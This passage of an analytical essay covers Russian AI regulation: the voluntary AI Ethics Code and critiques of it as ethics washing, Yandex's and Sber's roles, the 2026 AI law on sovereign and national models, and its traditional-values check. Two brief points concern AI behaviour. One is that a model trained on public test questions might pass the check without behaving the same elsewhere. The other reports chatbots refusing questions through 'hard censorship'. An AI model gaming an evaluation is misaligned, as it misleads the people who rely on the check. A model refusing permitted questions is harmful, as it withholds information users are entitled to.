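The most serious criticism of the Russian approach comes from Papyshev and Yarime (2022), in *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*, a peer-reviewed study of how Russia came to regulate AI through unenforceable ethical principles. They interviewed 50 policymakers, company representatives and academics in Russia and concluded that the country's large technology companies strongly influenced the rules and saw a chance to escape oversight by "washing out concrete regulatory measures from the policy".

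According to Papyshev and Yarime, the government wanted to protect the domestic technology sector against sanctions, partly by removing regulatory barriers for local companies. They say officials intentionally gave industry lighter rules because they believed the public would gain more from Russian innovation than from stronger consumer protection. Papyshev and Yarime call this a regulatory gift, as distinct from regulatory capture, in which an industry bends a regulator to its own interests.

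They argue that the harm can be unintended. Self-regulation gives companies an opportunity for "ethics washing", which means making ethical promises to look responsible while avoiding real constraints. Krainov's remark that the Code lets companies tell society "we are good" supports this worry, although he also argued that AI developers needed restraining.

Interviews are useful here because official documents seldom state the motives behind a policy. They are weaker evidence of who removed a particular rule, since participants may misremember or exaggerate their own influence, and officials have reason to present a concession as something they had planned. In their abstract, Papyshev and Yarime refer to "Russian big tech companies" as a group, without singling out Yandex or the Alliance. Their study appeared in December 2022, before the White Paper and most of the commission's recommendations,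 so it cannot settle what the Code has achieved since.

The drafting history only partly fits the argument. Removing the passages on liability and on AI's failures made the Strategy and the Code easier on developers, but the liability passage had been in Sber's own draft.

Sber is state-controlled, and it is both an author of the policy and a developer that benefits from it. This also makes it hard to tell whether Sber won the light rules by lobbying or the government chose them. Yandex is subject to the same light rules, but the evidence does not show that it brought them about.

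There is better evidence that Yandex has lobbied on data. In August 2026 Yandex, Sber, VK and the classified-ads site Avito were among the companies that asked the state to let them train AI models on Russians' personal data without consent, according to CNews' *Сбербанк, «Авито», VK и «Яндекс» возжелали без разрешения скармливать персональные данные россиян* (2026). The request supports the general claim that these companies seek looser rules, but it concerned legislation and came almost five years after the Code, so it is little evidence of why Yandex signed. It also exposes a weakness in the Code. The Code asks developers to use datasets obtained "without breaking the law", so it would probably be no obstacle if the state granted the request.

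### The case for self-regulation

The Code's vague qualifiers are another weakness, since two developers could do opposite things and both claim to follow it. Its defenders can reply that fixed rules often don't suit ethical questions. The commission, for example, considers it desirable to tell people that they are dealing with AI but rejects a universal requirement, because in many situations disclosure would be unjustified or the use of AI is already obvious.

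That is a good argument against one rule for every case, but it doesn't explain why the commission could not name the cases in which a company must disclose, such as a loan decision or medical advice. Kharitonova, arguing against early legislation, notes that the technology is still developing rapidly. Rapid change is a reason to revise rules often, and a voluntary code is easier to revise than a law. But this helps only if the commission makes the Code more specific over time, and its published answer on disclosure is no more specific than the clause it interprets.

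A stronger defence is that self-regulation prepares the way for law. At the mass signing in 2024, Senator Rukavishnikova said that wide voluntary compliance makes the Code's norms universal and that "in the future they may become the basis for federal laws". Recommender systems are the best example. The commission had a working group on them in 2022, and Russia adopted a law on them in July 2023. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) describes the law, which requires online services to disclose that they use such systems and to publish an explanation of them. Services must also not use them in ways that violate people's rights.

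Recommendations are central to Yandex's business, so this law is evidence that the Code did not protect the company from all binding rules. But Neznamov and colleagues do not claim that the law resulted from the commission's work, and the state may have decided on it independently.

They describe the Russian approach as a hybrid of law, ethics and technical standards. Yandex's self-driving cars show how the legal part works. Under a special regime created in 2022, the company may test cars with nobody inside at the Skolkovo and Innopolis technology centres if a person supervises them remotely. Since 2024 participants in such regimes have had to insure their liability for harm to people and property, and a commission can investigate who was responsible. The state relaxed some rules for Yandex, as Papyshev and Yarime would expect, but it also imposed duties that are not in the Code.

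All three authors worked at Sber, and Neznamov chairs the commission, so they have an interest in the system they defend. They cite surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2023. That suggests the rules did not hold the industry back, but it does not show that they protected anyone. Speakers at the commission's 2024 meeting also praised soft regulation for letting the industry grow faster than in stricter countries, but AI Alliance Russia gives no figures for the comparison.

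Defenders can also point to the Bank of Russia, the central bank, which could impose rules on the banks it supervises but also chose a voluntary AI ethics code for the financial market. In August 2026 large banks, including VTB, were joining it, according to Newsprom (2026). The central bank recommends that banks tell customers when they use AI, explain the risks and, in some cases, let customers refuse to deal with it. Its choice shows that a regulator able to impose binding rules may prefer voluntary ones, so the mere fact that rules are voluntary does not prove that technology companies got their way. But the central bank is part of the same state, and its choice may reflect the same policy.

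The state and Sber still favour voluntary documents. On 27 November 2026 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, and Sber's technology chief, Kirill Menshov, signed a manifesto on AI agents in software development, according to Kommersant's *На AI Journey подписали манифест о применении ИИ-агентов в разработке ПО* (2026). Under the manifesto, a human sets an agent's goal and powers, accepts the result and can stop the work at any time. Companies that join must calculate their metrics the same way, which could make them easier to compare than the Code's signatories. Kommersant does not name Yandex among those who signed the manifesto.

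The Code's successive drafts and the more than 300 proposals would help to decide between its critics and defenders by showing which measures disappeared and who had objected to them. To measure the Code's effects, researchers could compare signatories with similar companies that never joined, before and after the signing, on something observable such as whether their chatbots identify themselves. The working group on effectiveness could also publish its assessments, and the commission could publish the number and outcomes of complaints.

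If Yandex presented even one well-documented case in which it withdrew or changed a discriminatory system because of the Code, as Krainov's standard would require, that would be stronger evidence of the Code's effect than the number of signatories.

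## The revised strategy, the 2026 AI law and Yandex's place under them

### New owners and a larger Alliance

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex N.V. shares. In June the European Union sanctioned Arkady Volozh, the company's co-founder and chief executive, who then resigned. In July 2024 Yandex N.V. completed the sale of its Russian business, along with the Yandex name, to a consortium of Russian investors that included some of the company's managers. The agreed price was 475 billion rubles, about $5.2 billion when the parties announced the deal that February. The sale removed the foreign ownership that had troubled the Kremlin in 2019. This later mattered for AI policy because the 2026 AI law reserves its main benefits for developers under Russian control.

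Yandex remained a member of the Alliance, which had grown. By February 2024 the other members included Uralchem, the property developer Samolet and the food producer Rusagro, according to the Moscow technology university Skoltech (2024). Krainov sat on the Alliance's supervisory board and chaired its new Science Council, whose AI researchers were to recommend ways to support research. The board seat gave Yandex a say in the Alliance's general direction, though Sber chairs the board.

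### The February 2024 amendments

In an instruction listed on the national AI portal's page *Regulatory*, Putin told the Presidential Administration to prepare the decree amending the Strategy together with the government and the Alliance. This gave the Alliance the formal role promised to an unnamed business association in the 2019 text. He also recommended that the Alliance propose ways to give Russian developers access to databases. Yandex had an obvious interest in such access, but the portal does not record what any single member proposed.

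Putin signed the amendments, Decree No. 124, on 15 February 2024. They came to about 40 pages, according to TASS. They attributed part of Russia's difficulties to restrictions by "unfriendly" countries, and also acknowledged shortages of computing power, skilled staff and innovative research. Unlike the original, the revised Strategy has measurable goals for 2030. Annual sales of AI development and services should grow from 12 billion rubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion, and the number of AI graduates from 3,000 a year to 15,500. The share of citizens who trust AI should rise from 55 to 80 percent, which the state could achieve by improving products or through publicity alone.

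The new definitions include "large generative models" and strong AI, though the 2019 text had already described strong AI. DataGuidance lists new principles for regulation, among them human autonomy and free will, non-discrimination, responsibility, a risk-based approach and assessment by qualified experts, but mentions no safeguard specific to strong AI. Several of the principles resemble rules in the Code, which somewhat supports the claim that the Code prepares the way for firmer rules. But a strategy mainly directs the state, and the drafters may have taken the principles from elsewhere.

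AI Alliance Russia published comments on the revised Strategy from eight members. Alexey Shpilman of Gazprom Neft welcomed its attention to generative AI and to industry-specific models, which he expected to produce technical drawings of new devices. Dmitry Markov of MTS AI wanted it updated more often, always with business involved. None of the eight comments came from Yandex, although it was one of the few members with its own large language model.

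### From regulating AI to supporting large models

The first draft of the AI law was much broader than the law Putin signed. The government published the draft on 18 March 2026, and it covered the development, introduction and use of AI systems in Russia, according to the law firm BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). Another firm, KKMP, says the draft distinguished model developers, system operators, service owners and users, each with its own duties. A company that built a chatbot on somebody else's model would be an operator, and also a service owner if it opened the chatbot to the public. Yandex trains models, builds products on them and offers those products to the public, so it would probably have held at least three of the four roles.

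The draft also restricted sovereign and national models to Russian training data and to developers with Russian citizenship. Industry associations objected, as did the oil company Rosneft, the grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon, the online retailer Wildberries and the advertising company Russ. SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) reports their warning that the rules would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20 to 40 percent and double the time needed to release products. They argued that all Russian systems use foreign components and open datasets, and that too little Russian text is openly available. The cost estimates come from companies with an interest in lighter rules, but the shortage of Russian text is a real obstacle to training a large model. A presidential council on civil legislation also criticised the draft,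 according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

It is not known whether Yandex or the Alliance objected. Neither is among the named critics, though SecurityLab does not identify the associations. In April the Alliance set up a club for telecoms and technology companies to agree on common positions on AI use, and MegaFon attended the first meeting. The Alliance's summary does not mention the bill, and its news from the following months covers topics such as a school olympiad, a university ranking and an exhibition in Shanghai.

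In June the government presented a rewritten bill with 13 articles instead of 21 and a new title that referred to supporting AI rather than regulating it. The new version dropped the rule about Russian training data, the ban on cross-border AI, the category of "trusted" models and the duties of operators, service owners and users, according to ComNews' *Правительство представило новую версию закона об ИИ* (2026). Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) notes that the new version also omits the detailed division of liability. Something similar had happened to Sber's draft of the Strategy in 2019.

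Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the work, said thousands of companies and public bodies were using AI without a legal definition of it, and that the bill would give priority to Russian models. The head of Digital Economy, an industry organisation, approved of the narrower scope because it excluded small open-source tools, such as computer vision systems, which many smaller businesses use.

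Critics, including InfoWatch head Natalya Kasperskaya, objected that the new version did not protect citizens' rights and might entrench the largest companies, according to BFM.ru's *Касперская раскритиковала доработанный законопроект об ИИ* (2026). Her criticism carries some weight because InfoWatch was one of the Code's first signatories. An expert quoted by ComNews concluded that the law no longer regulates how AI is applied to people. For example, someone denied a loan by an algorithm seems to gain no new rights under the law.

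The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in all three readings within two days, as CNews reported. After the final vote on 8 July, its chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin, called it a framework law and said the Duma must return to its main provisions before the end of the year (State Duma, 2026). Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. The general provisions took effect on 1 September, and developers' duties and the rules on copyright and labelling take effect on 1 March 2027. The law provides for liability but does not yet set penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

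### Sovereign and national models

The 2026 AI law applies to large foundation models. It defines these as programs that have at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), can perform many different tasks at or above a human level, and can serve as a basis for other software. The law firm Firm.One gives YandexGPT, Sber's GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026).

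Only models classed as sovereign or national qualify for state support. Pepeliaev Group and the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) describe the requirements as follows.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the developer | Russian public bodies, or Russian citizens without another citizenship, control more than 50 percent of the votes | The same |
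| Location | Answers generated and data stored in Russian-owned data centres in Russia | The same |
| Content | State confirmation that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |
| Development | A Russian developer controls every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training | A Russian developer determines and changes the essential characteristics, such as structure and adjustable parameters |
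| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open licence |

SecurityLab reported in June that, according to unnamed sources, Sber's model met the criteria for a sovereign model and Yandex's met those for a national one. It did not give their reasons. A company controlled by private Russian citizens can also develop a sovereign model, so the difference must lie in how the two companies built their models, not in state ownership. Presumably the sources thought that Yandex relied on foreign open components or could not reproduce the full process on its own. A national model may start from a foreign one, as the open-source community site LINUX.ORG.RU (2026) notes.

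Yandex reportedly trained the model it released in September 2026 from scratch, which would strengthen its case for sovereign status by removing one obstacle. "From scratch" normally means that the developer did not start from another model's parameters. The developer may still have used foreign software or other components, and may not be able to repeat the whole process. No model could hold either status in September 2026, because the criteria take effect only in March 2027 and the government still has to set the procedure.

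National status alone would give Yandex most of the benefits. Developers in both categories may train their models on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is publicly available without technical restrictions. According to LINUX.ORG.RU, other developers will probably need agreements with copyright holders, even for much of the material that anyone can read online. Developers in both categories also qualify for access to data in federal information systems, under rules that the government will agree on with the FSB, the security service.

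The government can also require the exclusive use of such models in sensitive areas, including state information systems, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). If it reserved some of these areas for sovereign models alone, Sber could gain a market that Yandex could not enter. Models already in use in those areas on 1 March 2027 could stay until September 2032 if they process and store data in Russia.

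Firm.One says the support measures include the right to help draft ethical rules for AI and proposals for state policy. Yandex has long done both through the Alliance, but the law makes this a benefit tied to official status. Firm.One also warns that competition authorities could treat the largest developers as dominant companies, and that a separate proposal would classify AI as a strategic activity, requiring foreign investors to get state approval for some deals.

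Whatever their status, providers of large models must let users label AI-generated audio and images and tell them who owns the rights to the results. Developers of sovereign and national models must also take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. Yandex's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help with these requirements, but it could not replace the state's check because it concerns the company's management, not its models' answers.

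None of the duties that Firm.One lists concerns recursive self-improvement, although the law defines AI partly by its ability to improve its own functions. The law apparently adds nothing on this subject to clause 2.9 of the Code.

### The check against traditional values

The values come from a 2022 presidential decree, which lists dignity, patriotism, strong families and historical memory, among others. The decree also names the United States as a threat to them. The law leaves the procedure for testing models against these values to the government. Grigorenko said the aim was "to give Russian AI its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields, according to Interfax.

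On 17 August 2026 Kommersant, citing unnamed sources, reported that Yandex had presented the government with a concept for a national dataset of test tasks and reference answers. CNews went further, writing in its headline that Yandex was creating the test. Yandex denied this the same day, telling the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) that it had presented neither a concept nor a set of tests. It said it was one of several companies that had discussed possible approaches at a meeting in the digital development ministry, where it had argued that the contents of the dataset should be open, in line with the industry's usual practice. It gave the same account to the Moskva news agency (2026).

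Yandex took part in discussions about the check according to both versions, which differ on whether it brought its own plan. Kommersant relied on unnamed sources, and Yandex had good reason not to want to be associated with an ideological test. There is no record of the meeting to check either version against.

If the dataset were public, as Yandex argued it should be, users and researchers could see which answers the state expects on the war, the family or Russian history, and could object to them. Developers could also find out in advance what they would have to change. But they could train a model on the test questions, and it might then pass without behaving the same way in other conversations. Yandex's reported position was about access to the test, not whether there should be one.

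The check may affect answers even before it is written. *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, an analysis from the American think tank Atlantic Council, argues that developers who want official status have an incentive to go beyond what the law requires. They might have their models refuse more questions, leave out disputed facts or adopt official wording. Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister of digital development, said in April that AI should have censorship mechanisms for both questions and answers.

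Russian chatbots were cautious long before the new law. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study which found high levels of "hard censorship" in YandexGPT and GigaChat, meaning that they refused to answer instead of giving biased or incomplete replies. The Council gives no refusal rates and does not describe how the researchers chose their questions, so the finding is of little use for comparing the two models. In 2024 Krainov attributed Alice's silence to the risk of prosecution under laws already in force, and that risk remains. The values check adds a commercial reason for caution, since a developer whose model fails it could lose the copyright exemption and access to state customers.

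### Sovereign AI and the Code abroad

The official case for exporting Russian AI and AI ethics begins with the claim that Western models are not neutral. In a speech in late 2023, Putin warned that they reflect "norms of behavior, public policy, to which we object", as quoted in the Moscow Times opinion article *Russia China alliance would build artificial intelligence for dictators*. He proposed to raise the matter during Russia's presidency of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, and called for an update to the Code. The Moscow Times' contributor saw this as an attempt to obtain AI that would conform to the Kremlin's will without building it all in Russia.

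Sber now uses the argument to seek customers abroad. According to the Atlantic Council, Vedyakhin told Reuters in June 2026 that the bank hoped to find customers in Asia, Africa, Oceania and Latin America, in countries that want their own AI but can't afford to develop it. He conceded that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign models, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt to local needs. The 2026 AI law supports this effort, as one of its aims is to promote Russian models abroad.

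The Alliance presents Yandex as part of the export offer. In *Members of the AI Alliance are laying* (2026), published during an AI conference in Shanghai, Vedyakhin said that the Alliance's members formed "the main foundation of Russia's sovereign AI". His first example was Yandex's Alice AI family, which includes models for text, images and search. He used "sovereign" more loosely than the law does, since a month earlier sources quoted by SecurityLab had put Yandex's model in the law's national category rather than its sovereign one. AI Alliance Russia quotes Vedyakhin at length but nobody from Yandex, so the statement is better evidence of Sber's export plans than of Yandex's.

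At the 2026 conference of the British Association for Slavonic and East European Studies, Anna Ryzhova argued that AI ethics lets Russia claim global leadership without technological supremacy. She also said that Russian regulations promote openness, while the state governs foreign language models mainly by controlling infrastructure and less by direct censorship, according to the University of Passau's *Authoritarian AI project hosts panel at BASEES 2026 conference*.

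Russia's market position makes the first part of her argument plausible. The Atlantic Council reports that imports of AI-related chips were 84 percent lower in 2024 than in the years before the war, and that Sber was looking for Chinese chips for GigaChat in May 2026. A country in that position can collect foreign signatures for an ethics code far more easily than it can sell the best models. The 2026 AI law also fits her point about infrastructure. The government dropped the ban on cross-border AI, but it can still shut foreign models out of sensitive areas by requiring the use of models that run in Russian-owned data centres.

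Control over Russian models, however, is more direct, because a developer such as Yandex must submit the model itself to an ideological check to gain official status. The edition of the Code for foreign readers has no such requirement and lets each signatory follow its own national law. Foreign organisations can therefore sign it without accepting Russia's traditional values. This makes the Code easier to promote but a poor guide to how the Russian state governs AI at home.

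Defenders of the export policy rightly say that countries without their own models depend on foreign companies whose training data and rules they did not choose, but buying from Russia may only change the supplier. The Atlantic Council asks whether a foreign government would get a copy of the model that it could run and modify itself, or only access to a service in Russia. If it got only access, the government's data could be subject to Russian law, and the provider would decide on updates and content filters. The 2026 AI law does not guarantee foreign customers a copy or protection from Russian jurisdiction.
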